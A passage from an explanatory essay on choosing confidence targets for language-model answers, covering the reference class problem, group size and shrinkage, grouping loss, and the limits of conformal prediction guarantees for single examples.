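- The subjective interpretation treats probability as a degree of belief. If beliefs have to match known frequencies, one must again choose which frequencies.

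Some versions avoid the problem, for example by allowing any degrees of belief that are consistent with each other. Hájek calls these "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why anyone should use probabilities as a guide to action. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar argument about medicine. Jonathan Fuller had proposed that doctors should treat probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients. Devanesan replies that the real difficulty is deciding which objective considerations should determine those beliefs. Similarly, describing a model's "85%" as its degree of belief does not help a trainer choose the target.

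Hájek separates two forms of the problem. The metaphysical form is the question of what the probability of a single case really is. His simple answer is that probabilities are always conditional on something. He takes conditional probability as basic, whereas textbooks usually define the probability of $A$ given $B$ from unconditional probabilities, as $P(A \cap B)/P(B)$. In his example, John Smith has a probability of living to 61 given that he is a consumptive Englishman aged 50, but no unconditional probability of living to 61. So the three figures for Alfred don't contradict each other, because each has a different condition.

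The epistemic form of the problem is deciding which of these probabilities to rely on, and Hájek concedes that it remains. A trainer faces this form when they know that the model is 85% accurate on astronomy questions and 40% accurate on questions with numerical answers, but still have to choose a target for the Neptune question. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, adds that even specifying the condition may not determine a single probability, since two mortality tables can give different survival rates for the same kind of person.

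### From groups to individuals, and back

Dawid, a statistician, distinguishes two ways to connect single cases with groups. In *group-to-individual* reasoning, we start from group frequencies and look for the one that applies to an individual. In *individual-to-group* reasoning, we start from a probability for each individual and test these probabilities against group frequencies.

To show the problem with the group-to-individual approach, Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. One could estimate Karl's chance of failing from his failure rate on other exams, or from other students' failure rate on this one. Each estimate is reasonable for someone who has only that information, but the two will usually differ. If Karl can retake the exam as often as he likes, one could also use his failure rate over many attempts. A language model has counterparts to all three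 rates: its accuracy on other questions, other models' accuracy on this question, and its accuracy over repeated attempts at this question.

Karl's rate over many attempts looks like the best candidate for his "true" risk, because information about other students and exams would not change it. Dawid still doubts that it is, since failing once might make Karl more likely to fail again. He compares this to an urn that starts with one red and one green ball. After each draw, one returns the ball and adds another of the same colour. The long-run share of red draws could settle anywhere between 0 and 1, but the chance of drawing red the first time is 1/2. The objection is weaker for a language model that answers in separate conversations, because its earlier attempts don't affect its later ones.

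Dawid sees no clear reason why a frequency should approach a stable value as one adds more information about a person. This would also be difficult to check, because the class of people who match on every detail shrinks until only one person is left.

The individual-to-group approach makes more progress. Suppose it rains only on odd-numbered days and a forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain. The forecasts are calibrated over all days, but not over the odd-numbered days alone. Dawid requires forecasts to match the frequencies on every subset of days that one could select using the forecaster's own information. He proved that any two sets of forecasts that use only this information and meet this requirement must get ever closer to each other as the days go on.

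The forecasts that the tests determine depend on the forecaster's information. In one of Dawid's examples, a questionnaire sorts offenders into nine categories of violence risk. If a forecaster knows only the category, the right forecast for each person is the reoffending rate in that person's category. Likewise, a shared target is the right confidence for someone who knows only which group the answer belongs to. A model that has read the question knows more. Forecasts that use the extra information properly will vary within the group, but their mean will still equal the group's accuracy.

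Dawid's result has serious limits. It guarantees the agreement only in the long run, so one could change the forecasts for any finite number of days without failing the tests. No general method is certain to produce forecasts that pass. Dawid suggests that it may be worth deliberately using only a few characteristics, because forecasts that use less information are easier to get right.

### Choosing the sets instead of the class

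Höltgen argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem. In his account, every probability comes from a *prediction method*. Someone selects some facts about a situation and applies a rule that turns them into a number. The number depends on the method and is not a property of the event, so there is no correct class to discover. What one can check is whether a set of predictions $p_1, \dots, p_d$ is calibrated for the outcomes $y_1, \dots, y_d$, which Höltgen defines as

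$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i = \sum_{i=1}^{d} y_i.$$

Predictions are calibrated on a set if the predicted number of events in it equals the actual number. This is broader than the usual definition of calibration because the predictions in a set can differ. Different methods may be calibrated on different sets, so one should choose a method designed to be calibrated on the sets one cares about.

Which sets matter depends on the decisions people will make. Höltgen gives the example of someone who loses 1 unit by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 units by getting caught in the rain without one. This person should carry the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 25%. Predicting the total loss from this policy requires forecasts that are calibrated on the days when they are above 25% and on the days when they are below it. Similarly, if users check every answer a model gives with less than 75%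 confidence, its confidences should be calibrated on the answers below 75% and on those above it.

This is an improvement for a trainer, who often knows how people will use the confidences but not which class an answer really belongs to. But it doesn't determine the target for a single answer. Suppose the trainer wants calibration on both astronomy and numerical questions. The 20 questions in the overlap could all get a target of 0%, or all get 100%, as long as the targets for the other questions compensate. Requiring calibration on more sets narrows the options, but Höltgen notes that calibration for every possible policy would require perfect predictions of 0 or 1. Reichenbach's rule leads to the same result if one ignores the need for reliable statistics.

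He also accepts that calibration is a lot to hope for when someone makes only a few grave decisions, such as choosing a cancer treatment. Roth and Tolbert reach a similar position through different reasoning. They argue that the problem shrinks when a model makes many predictions but remains for each individual prediction.

### Can a confidence target be true?

The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure apparently came from statistics on women with similar gene mutations, and Dawid asks whether she was right to treat it as her own risk. Höltgen answers that she was, as long as one understands that the risk depends on a model and is not an objective fact about her. On his view, a confidence target can be useful or useless for a purpose, but there is no true value for it to match.

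Dawid agrees that objective individual risks do not exist, but he would still call some targets wrong, because a set of forecasts can fail its tests. Reichenbach held that a probability has only a "fictitious" meaning for a single case, taken from the class. For Kyburg, a target can be correct relative to what the trainer knows, so two trainers with different records could correctly choose different targets. Salmon's view is the most compatible with a target being true, since an answer in a homogeneous class would have a true probability, but the trainer could never confirm it.

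If Hájek is right, "85%" is incomplete and can't be true or false until a condition is added, as in "85% given that this is an astronomy question." This suggests training a model to include the condition in its self-report. "I get about 85% of astronomy questions right" would be true even if the model's answer about Neptune were almost certainly wrong.

Most of this debate concerns events that happen once. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) points out that outcomes can't fully determine the individual risks that make up a group's risk. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) illustrates this with two imaginary worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain, and in the other, God has chosen half the days at random to have a 100% chance and the rest to have none. No one could tell from weather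 records which of the two worlds they live in.

With one grade per answer, a trainer is in the same position. A group accuracy of 50% could mean that every item probability is 50%, or that half are 100% and half are 0%. But a language model, unlike the weather, can face the same question again, so the trainer can distinguish these cases by collecting ten answers to each question. The item probability $\eta(x)$ is then a frequency that can be compared with a target, although it still depends on the prompt's wording and the temperature.

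## How large should the groups be?

A language model can answer the same question many times, so it makes sense to ask how far a confidence target lies from the item probability $\eta(x)$. A trainer with one grade per answer can't measure this distance for any single question, but can work out its average for a given way of forming groups. Large groups mix easy questions with hard ones. Small groups may avoid this, but they have too few grades to estimate the group's accuracy well.

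### Spread and sampling error

Suppose a trainer draws $n$ questions independently at random from a group $T$, grades the model's answers, and uses the share correct, $\hat p_T$, as the target for one more random question $x$ from the group. The error of this target is

$$\hat p_T - \eta(x) = \bigl(\hat p_T - p_T\bigr) + \bigl(p_T - \eta(x)\bigr).$$

The first bracket is the luck of the sample, and the second is how unusual $x$ is for its group. Both are zero on average. They are also independent, because the average leaves out the grade of $x$ itself. The expected squared error is therefore the sum of their variances:

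$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat p_T - \eta(x))^2\bigr] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\eta(x) \mid x \in T\bigr)}_{\text{within-group spread}} + \underbrace{\frac{p_T(1-p_T)}{n}}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

Grading more answers from the same group reduces only the second term.

This example uses 1,000 graded answers to different questions. Half the questions are easy, with an item probability of 0.9, and half are hard, with an item probability of 0.3. Overall accuracy is 0.6, and each item probability differs from it by 0.3, so the spread of the whole set is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. The last column below is the square root of the total error, in percentage points.

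| Target based on | Within-group spread | Sampling error | Total | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 answers | 0.090 | 0.0002 | 0.090 | 30 points |
| 500 answers of the same kind | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 2 points |
| Five answers of the same kind | 0 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 17 points |
| Five answers from both kinds, drawn at random | 0.090 | 0.048 | 0.138 | 37 points |
| The answer's own grade | 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 39 points |

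The two true groups are about 300 times better than one big group. Groups of five are still better than one big group if each contains only one kind of question, but random groups of five are worse. So small groups help only if they separate questions that really differ in difficulty.

Sampling error is largest when accuracy is 50%. At that accuracy, the standard error is 0.05 for a target based on 100 answers, as in CalibratedMath, and 0.29 for one based on three answers, as in most APRICOT clusters.

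Both assumptions can fail. Questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together, and then $n$ overstates the evidence. If 100 answers come from ten passages, ten from each, and the grades within a passage have a correlation of 0.3, they are worth only about 27 independent answers. Including the question's own grade also changes the formula. With $n$ grades in all, the error becomes

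$$\frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}(\eta) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\eta(1-\eta)]}{n}.$$

For random groups of three from the 1,000 answers, this gives 0.11, compared with 0.21 for a target based on the other two answers alone. A question's own grade is noisy, but it is the only one in the group that is certain to be about that question.

### When is a split worth it?

Suppose a group with $n$ graded answers consists of two equal halves whose accuracies differ by $d$. Splitting it reduces the within-group spread by $d^2/4$ and roughly doubles the sampling error. The split therefore pays if

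$$d > 2\sqrt{\frac{p_T(1-p_T)}{n}},$$

approximately. The right-hand side is also the standard error of the observed difference between the halves. This is a lower bar than a significance test, which needs an observed difference of about two standard errors. For the group with accuracies of 75% and 65% in its two halves, a test on 100 answers would usually miss the difference, yet splitting would slightly improve the targets.

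Real questions rarely fall into two neat kinds. Suppose instead that the item probabilities of the 1,000 questions fall evenly from 0.9 to 0.3, and that the trainer can sort the questions by difficulty. Cutting the list into $J$ equal groups gives an error of about

$$\frac{0.03}{J^2} + \frac{0.21\,J}{1000}.$$

With about 1,000 graded answers, the error is lowest at seven groups of about 140, at 0.002, or a typical miss of under 5 points. One big group has an error of 0.03, and 200 groups of five have an error of 0.042. With 10,000 graded answers, the best choice is about 14 groups of 700. So as the data grow, the trainer should both add groups and make each one larger.

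### Shrinking small groups towards larger ones

A trainer doesn't have to choose between a small group and the larger group that contains it. If the model got $k$ of $n$ answers right in the small group, and the larger group has accuracy $p_0$, the target can be

$$\frac{k + m\,p_0}{n + m}.$$

The larger group then counts as much as $m$ extra answers, of which a share $p_0$ were correct. This adjustment, called *shrinkage*, comes from the *beta-binomial model*, which assumes that the true accuracies of small groups follow a beta distribution with mean $p_0$.

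Suppose the model got three out of three right, and the prior counts as ten answers at 60% accuracy. The target is $(3+6)/13 = 0.69$, rather than the raw group accuracy of 1. If all three answers were wrong, the target would be 0.46, and 30 out of 30 correct would give 0.90. For the multiplications by eleven in Kyburg's problem, with 6 of 10 correct against a broad accuracy of 30%, the same prior weight gives a target of 0.45. Shrinkage changes the target gradually as the grades come in, whereas Kyburg's rule could jump from one class to the other when the confidence level changed.

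The weight $m$ is an assumption about how much groups differ. Under the beta distribution, the variance of the true group accuracies is $p_0(1-p_0)/(m+1)$, so a prior equivalent to ten answers at 60% accuracy implies a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. A trainer with many groups can estimate $m$ from how much more the observed accuracies vary than sampling error would explain. A *hierarchical model* does this at several levels at once. It could shrink the accuracy estimate for multiplication by eleven towards the estimate for two-digit multiplication, and shrink that towards the estimate for arithmetic in general.

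In the example with two kinds of question, the best weight on the overall accuracy of 60% is only 1.67 answers, because the kinds differ so much. Shrinking the groups of five towards 60% with this weight lowers their error from 0.030 to 0.0225. Shrinkage helps single grades more. A right answer gets a target of 75% and a wrong one 37.5%, which lowers the error from 0.15 to 0.056. That is also better than the 0.09 from using the overall accuracy as the target for every question. These errors are all still far larger than the 0.0003 from knowing which questions are hard.

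Shrinkage reduces the average error over many groups, but it can increase the error for an unusual group. If the three correct answers were multiplications by ten, where the true accuracy is 97%, the raw estimate of 100% would be much closer than the shrunken estimate of 69%.

Shrinking a small group's estimate also requires a larger group to shrink it towards, and a small group can belong to several. Astronomy questions with numerical answers, for example, belong both to astronomy questions and to questions with numerical answers. In *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (2010), the mathematician James Franklin says that how to combine statistics from such overlapping classes is an unsolved problem. A hierarchical model can include an effect for each property, but without data on questions that have both properties, the modeller has to assume how the two effects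 combine.

### What calibration leaves out

A trainer can't detect within-group spread by checking calibration. Let $S$ be the confidence a model states and $C$ the true accuracy among all answers with that confidence. The expected Brier score then splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(S-Y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-\eta)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\eta(1-\eta)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

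The *grouping loss* is the variance of item probabilities among answers that get the same confidence. If a model states 60% on all 1,000 questions, its calibration loss is 0, its grouping loss is 0.09 and its irreducible loss is 0.15, for a Brier score of 0.24. If it states 90% on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones, its calibration loss is still 0, but its grouping loss also falls to 0 and its Brier score falls to 0.15.

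*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that calibration is a property of a confidence function together with a set of questions. A model can therefore lose its calibration when the mix of questions changes. If 80% of users' questions are hard, the model's accuracy falls to 42%, and always stating 60% makes it overconfident, while stating 90% on easy questions and 30% on hard ones keeps it calibrated.

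How much grouping loss matters depends on what people do with the confidences. If a user spends 1 minute checking an answer and loses 4 minutes by relying on a wrong one, checking is worthwhile when confidence is below 75%. If every answer has 60% confidence, the user checks all 1,000, which takes 1,000 minutes. If the easy answers have 90% and the hard ones 30%, the user checks only the 500 hard ones and relies on about 50 wrong answers among the easy ones, losing about 700 minutes in total. But if relying on a wrong answer lost 20 minutes, the user should check everything in either case, and the grouping loss would do no harm. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on this kind of harm, which help identify when recalibration is enough and when grouping loss dominates.

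Even the answers to one question can be a mixed group if the model sees different evidence each time. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* splits the error in a model's confidence into two parts, the error in its average confidence on each question and the error from not following changes in the evidence. It proves that calibration limits only the first part.

#### Measuring the hidden spread

Grouping loss is hard to measure because it depends on the unknown item probabilities. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) estimates a lower bound by dividing examples with similar confidence into regions and comparing the regions' accuracies. If answers given with 70% confidence split into two equal regions with accuracies of 60% and 80%, the grouping loss at that level is at least 0.01. Any variation within the regions would increase it.

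Without some care, the method could overestimate the spread. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a decision tree to choose the regions on half of the data, then compute the accuracies on the other half. They also subtract an estimate of the sampling error, since small regions would differ by chance even if every item had the same probability. Finally, they remove the spread that comes from putting slightly different confidences in one bin.

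They applied this to image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested on ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of object as paintings, toys or tattoos. One network, ConvNeXt Tiny, had a calibration loss of 0.017 and a grouping loss of at least 0.036. Standard recalibration, which maps each confidence to the accuracy observed at that level, removed the calibration loss but left the grouping loss at 0.039. For another network, ViT L-16, the grouping loss was 0.044 before recalibration and 0.043 after. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the estimated grouping loss was at most 0.003 for every network.

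The same pattern appeared with BART, an early language model trained to recognise five topics of Yahoo Answers questions. The researchers found no grouping loss on those topics, but a loss of at least 0.015 on five new topics, both before and after recalibration. A trainer should therefore worry most about hidden spread when the questions differ from the model's training questions.

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, extended the measurement to models that generate answers. They asked LLaMA, Mistral and Mixtral models for people's birth dates, the founders of companies and the composers of songs, with about 10,000 questions of each type. When they asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured its confidence by the agreement between repeated answers, its calibration looked good overall and was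 satisfactory for Americans and French people, but it was very poor for nearly all Indian and Chinese people.

Some of their Brier scores are as high as 1.6, which is possible only if they add the squared errors for both outcomes, so the figures here are half of theirs. Before recalibration, the estimated grouping loss was below 0.01 in 13 of 17 combinations of model, method and question type, and usually much smaller than the calibration loss. The main exception was the composer questions, where Mistral-7B's stated percentages had a calibration loss of 0.473 and a grouping loss of 0.048. Recalibration cut the calibration loss to 0.0002 but the grouping loss only to 0.046. When the researchers instead used a decision tree to split the questions into eight groups and recalibrated each one separately, the grouping loss fell to about 0.004. These are old, small models, and newer ones may well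 have a different balance between the two losses.

Recalibration can even increase grouping loss. With LLaMA-7B's agreement scores on the composer questions, the loss rose from 0.023 to 0.044. The likely reason, according to *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), is that recalibration can assign the same number to answers that previously had different scores. But merging confidences that are already close adds little grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that sorting a calibrated model's confidences into $N$ equal intervals adds at most $1/(4N^2)$. With five intervals, as in Lin and colleagues' five-word scale, this bound is 0.01.

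### Choosing the groups from data

A trainer with one grade per answer can compare several groupings and keep the best. The comparison has to use fresh grades, because the smallest groups always look best on the answers used to set their targets. The table gives the expected scores for the 1,000 answers. The last column gives the *Akaike information criterion* (AIC), which estimates performance on new data from the existing grades.

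| Grouping | Brier score, same answers | Brier score, fresh answers | AIC (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 0.240 | 0.240 | 1,350 |
| Two true groups | 0.150 | 0.150 | 940 |
| 200 groups of five, each of one kind | 0.120 | 0.180 | 1,110 |
| Each answer's own grade | 0 | 0.300 | 2,000 |

On fresh answers, the expected Brier score is the irreducible loss of 0.15 plus the error of the target, so the grouping with the lowest expected score also has the best targets. The trainer can therefore compare groupings without ever observing an item's probability. Other proper scoring rules, which reward honest probabilities, can serve the same purpose.

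The AIC is $2K - 2\ln L$, where $K$ is the number of group accuracies the trainer has to estimate and $L$ is the probability of the observed grades given those accuracies. A lower AIC is better. Each additional group adds 2 to the AIC, so it is worth including only if it raises $\ln L$ by more than 1. The AIC is only a rough guide for groups as small as five, but here it ranks the four groupings in the same order as the fresh answers do.

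#### Cheng's proposal for the courts

Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, proposed using such criteria to settle disputes over reference classes in court. In his example, a woman develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. To make her risk without the spill look small, she compares herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The defendant points out that she smokes. Cheng argues that choosing between these classes is the same problem as choosing how complicated a curve to draw through scattered points, because a class that is too narrow fits the noise and one that is too broad misses a real pattern.

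Cheng accepts that nobody knows how to find the best model, and therefore the best reference class. He thinks courts don't need to, because each side proposes a class and the court only has to decide which of the two is better. This is a reasonable answer for a court, but a trainer has no opposing parties to propose classes. Someone has to think of grouping questions by topic, length or number of digits before using any criterion to compare the groupings.

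In his reply to Cheng, Franklin suggests *feature selection*, which searches a large set of recorded properties for those that correlate with the outcome. The right class is then the set of cases that share all the relevant properties, as long as it is large enough for a reliable estimate. This only partly solves the problem, because the search covers only recorded properties, and few or no cases may share all the relevant ones.

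Trying many ways to divide the answers also increases the risk of overfitting. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* argues that criteria like the AIC can't prevent overfitting if people design the candidates after seeing the data, or include many candidates without a positive reason for each. The AIC accepts an irrelevant division of a group into two about 16% of the time, compared with 5% for the usual significance test, so a trainer who tries 20 such divisions will almost certainly find one that passes. With 1,000 answers at 60% accuracy, adopting the division that looks best adds only about 0.001 to the error of the targets. With 20 answers, it adds about 0.05, so the danger is greatest when the trainer keeps dividing groups that are already small. The trainer can test the final division fairly with grades that weren't used in the search.

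### Neighbourhoods instead of fixed groups

Fixed groups can give similar questions very different targets. If a trainer sorts questions by length and starts a new group at 20 words, a 19-word question and a 20-word question can get very different targets, while a 20-word question shares its target with a 40-word one. *On the Richness of Calibration* (Höltgen and Williamson, 2023) considers two alternatives that build a separate group around each question. One uses the $k$ most similar questions, called the $k$ nearest neighbours. The other, a *kernel*, uses all the questions but gives more weight to the more similar ones. The paper studies these groups as a way to test predictions, but a trainer can average the grades in the same way to set targets.

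With nearest neighbours, the trainer sets the sample size $k$ directly, and each question sits in the middle of its own group. Höltgen and Williamson prove that the calibration error measured on such groups approaches the true error for the individual question as the number of graded questions $N$ grows, provided that $k$ also grows without limit and $k/N$ goes to zero. In the error formula, the sampling error vanishes only if $k$ grows without limit, and the spread vanishes only if the neighbours become an ever smaller share of the data, and so more alike.

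One drawback is that some questions belong to many more neighbourhoods than others. Höltgen and Williamson show that when questions are represented by $d$ numbers, one question can belong to as many as $2d(k-1)+1$ neighbourhoods, or to all $N$ if that is fewer, while another belongs only to its own. With 768 numbers per question, a common size for embeddings, and $k = 100$, the limit is about 152,000. In this worst case, one wrongly graded answer could affect a very large number of targets.

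Neighbourhoods also require a measure of similarity, and Höltgen and Williamson acknowledge that people rarely have a principled one. For confidence targets, the ideal measure would place questions close together when the model is equally likely to get them right. Embeddings mostly capture meaning, so they may place "What is 10 × 10?" close to "What is 47 × 83?" even though the model is probably more likely to get the first one right. As with fixed groups, a trainer can compare similarity measures and values of $k$ by their scores on fresh answers. Höltgen and Williamson conclude that no general rule can settle the best group size, because it depends so strongly on the data distribution.

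## What can be guaranteed about a single example?

A target can have a small average error over a group and still be far off for one member, as the 30% target is for "10 × 10". A trainer might therefore want a *distribution-free* guarantee about each answer, meaning one that doesn't depend on assumptions about how accuracy varies between questions. Most results about such guarantees concern sets of possible outcomes, but similar limits apply to probabilities.

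### Conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered *conformal prediction* in the 1990s. It turns any model's predictions into sets that contain the truth at a promised rate. Suppose a model dates historical events, and a trainer wants ranges that contain the true year 90% of the time. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Take 99 questions with known answers that played no part in training (the *calibration examples*), and score each by how many years the model was off.
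2. Find the 90th smallest score, say 12 years.
3. For a new question, output every year within 12 years of the model's answer.

If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. So it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest, in which case the range contains the true year. With $n$ calibration examples and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest calibration score. This works even for a terrible model, although its ranges will be wide.

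The promised rate is an average over all questions, which statisticians call *marginal coverage*. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose predictions hold for 95% of patients. The predictions might still never hold for patients under 25, if they hold often enough for older patients. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, found a milder imbalance in a spam filter with a target error rate of 5%. The actual rate was 5.8% overall, but 3.6% for genuine emails and 9.1% for spam.

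### Coverage for every example

A patient would prefer *conditional coverage*, where the promised rate holds for each possible example $x$:

$$\Pr\bigl(Y \in C(x) \mid X = x\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every distribution and almost every } x.$$

Vovk proved that no useful method can achieve this. His theorem applies to any method that learns from a finite number of independent examples, and to any $x$ that has zero probability of recurring exactly, such as a patient's precise measurements. If the outcome is a number, the prediction set must be infinitely long with probability at least $1-\alpha$. If the outcome is a category, the set must include each category with probability at least $1-\alpha$. At the 90% level, a set predicting whether a model's answer is right must include "right" at least 90% of the time and "wrong" at least 90% of the time, even if the model never makes mistakes.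 A trainer could do as well by ignoring the data and outputting both outcomes 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

Vovk adapted this from a lemma about numerical outcomes in Lei and Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012). The lemma shows that a method with conditional coverage must produce sets of unlimited length arbitrarily close to any such $x$.

A single question illustrates the proof. Suppose a trainer grades a model's answers to 1,000 randomly drawn questions, and question $x$ has a one-in-a-million chance of coming up on each draw. Two models behave identically on all other questions, but the first always gets $x$ right and the second always gets it wrong. The sample includes $x$ only about 0.1% of the time, so the trainer nearly always sees the same data from both models. The set for $x$ must include "wrong" at least 90% of the time for the second model, so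 it must also do so at least 89.9% of the time for the first, which always gets $x$ right. If $x$ has zero probability of recurring, repeating the argument with smaller and smaller regions around $x$ shrinks the 0.1-point difference to zero.

*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) derives the same impossibility from classical results about statistical tests, so the problem isn't specific to conformal prediction.

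### Coverage for every large group

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible, in which the promised rate holds for every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of all examples. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this means 90% coverage in every group that contains at least 5% of the questions.

One easy solution is to require 99.5% coverage overall, so that the sets miss the truth on at most 0.5% of questions. Even if all these misses fall in one group with 5% of the questions, that group's error rate is at most 10%. In general, marginal coverage of $1-\alpha\delta$ keeps the error rate at or below $\alpha$ in any group that makes up at least a fraction $\delta$ of the questions. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do meaningfully better when examples never recur exactly. If a model's errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread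 everywhere, a 99.5% range is 71% wider than a 90% range, and the lower bound they proved on the average width is exactly the width of the 99.5% range.

The guarantee requires such wide sets because it covers every large group, including groups that nobody could identify in advance. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of being right on each question. The set {right} then has 97% coverage, well above 90%. But one possible group consists of all the questions the model will get wrong, plus enough others to make up 5% of the total. In this group, {right} misses the actual outcome 60% of the time. To reduce the miss rate to 10%, the sets must include "wrong" for five-sixths of the questions that the model will get wrong. The trainer doesn't know which questions those are, so the sets must include "wrong" for about five-sixths of all questions. Requiring 99.5% coverage overall leads to the same fraction.

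Few users would care about such a strange group, so Barber and colleagues also considered narrower collections, such as all neighbourhoods of similar examples. The difficulty depends on the collection's *VC dimension*, the largest number of points from which its groups can pick out every possible subset. For round neighbourhoods in a space of $d$ dimensions, it is $d+1$, or 769 for embeddings with 768 numbers. With 383 or fewer calibration examples, a guarantee for every such neighbourhood containing at least 5% of the questions is no easier than one for every group of that size, although this result uses a slightly stronger form of the guarantee. The positive result requires the VC dimension to be small compared with $\delta n/\log^2 n$. Ignoring an unspecified constant, that would take more than three million calibration examples.

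### Coverage for a list of groups

It is much easier to give a guarantee for a short list of groups. If the groups don't overlap, the trainer can find a separate threshold for each, and the argument about ranks then applies within each group. When Vovk did this for the spam filter, the error rate was about 5.1% for both genuine emails and spam.

Each group needs enough calibration examples. With eight examples and 90% coverage, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every possible outcome. A group therefore needs at least nine examples to give a useful set at the 90% level, 19 at 95%, and 199 at 99.5%. With only nine, the threshold is the worst score in the group, and coverage depends heavily on luck. If there are no tied scores, a threshold from nine examples has a 13% chance of covering less than 80% of new questions, compared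 with well under 1% for one from 99 examples. Vovk recommends keeping categories to no fewer than about 100 examples. Small groups can also make the sets needlessly wide. According to *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), coverage can exceed the guaranteed rate by up to about $1/(n_g+1)$ in a group with $n_g$ examples, or 3 percentage points with 32 examples and 0.3 with 355.

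Overlapping groups are harder. Dividing them into cells that don't overlap soon leaves too few examples in each. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) simulated a problem with eight possible outcomes, four groups (three of which overlap) and 100 calibration examples. With a separate threshold for each of the eight cells, 48% of the cells got the highest possible threshold, and the average prediction set contained 6.3 of the eight outcomes. Calibrating the four original groups instead, and using the largest threshold that applied to each example, reduced the average set to 4.6 outcomes, and 0.1% of the groups got the highest threshold.

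Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, developed a more general method. They start from the fact that exact conditional coverage is equivalent to

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[f(X)\bigl(\mathbf 1\{Y \in C(X)\} - (1-\alpha)\bigr)\Bigr] = 0 \quad \text{for every function } f.$$

The function $f$ gives each example a weight. The equation is marginal coverage if $f$ is 1 everywhere, and coverage within a group if $f$ is 1 inside that group and 0 outside. Guaranteeing the equation for every $f$ is impossible, so the trainer chooses a limited class, such as all weighted sums of the indicators for 20 overlapping groups. The method replaces the single threshold with one that depends on the same features. To decide whether a possible outcome belongs in the set, it adds the new example with that outcome to the calibration data, fits the thresholds by quantile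 regression, and includes the outcome if its score is no higher than the new example's threshold.

For a list $\mathcal G$ of groups, coverage in each group $G$ is at least $1-\alpha$. If there are no tied scores, it exceeds this by at most

$$\frac{|\mathcal G|}{(n+1)\Pr(X \in G)}.$$

With 20 groups and 10,000 calibration examples, the excess is at most 4 percentage points for a group with 5% of the questions. With 1,000 examples, the bound is 40 points, which is useless, but a randomised version of the method gives exactly 90% coverage at any sample size. The guarantee also holds under some changes in the mix of questions. If the groups are "easy" and "hard", coverage stays at 90% or more when the share of hard questions rises from 50% to 80%.

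A class with more features than calibration examples would make every prediction set infinite. For very flexible classes, Gibbs and colleagues therefore penalise complicated thresholds. Coverage is then no longer exact, but they can estimate how far it will be from the target rate for a given $f$.

Recent work has improved these methods without removing the basic limits. In simulations with four overlapping groups, *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) found that its own method and that of Gibbs and colleagues had accurate coverage in every group, while standard conformal prediction did worse. *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* (2026) extends group guarantees to calibration data that several organisations hold separately, but only for a finite list of groups fixed in advance. To help detect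 problems outside the listed groups, *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) provides software that measures how far a method is from conditional coverage.

### From sets to probabilities

Prediction sets aren't much use when the only outcomes are right and wrong. If the item probability $\eta(x)$ is 0.7 for every question, a 90% prediction set must include both outcomes for at least two-thirds of the questions, even if the trainer knows everything about the model. An interval that contains $\eta(x)$ would be more useful.

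Barber (2020) proved in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* that such intervals must be wide. If a method's intervals contain $\eta(x)$ for 90% of questions under every distribution, and questions never recur, then the intervals must also contain the outcome, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. The intervals must average at least 90 percentage points wide if $\eta(x)$ is 0.5 for every question, and at least 25 points if it is 0.95. More data doesn't help, because with one grade per question, we can't tell whether every question has a probability of 50% or half have 0% and half have 100%, and the intervals must allow for both.

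Calibration is a weaker goal because it concerns only the overall accuracy of answers that share a confidence. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) show in *Distribution-free binary classification* that every perfectly calibrated set of confidences is equivalent to dividing the examples into groups and using each group's accuracy as its confidence. There could be a single group, or the groups could be so fine that each confidence equals $\eta(x)$.

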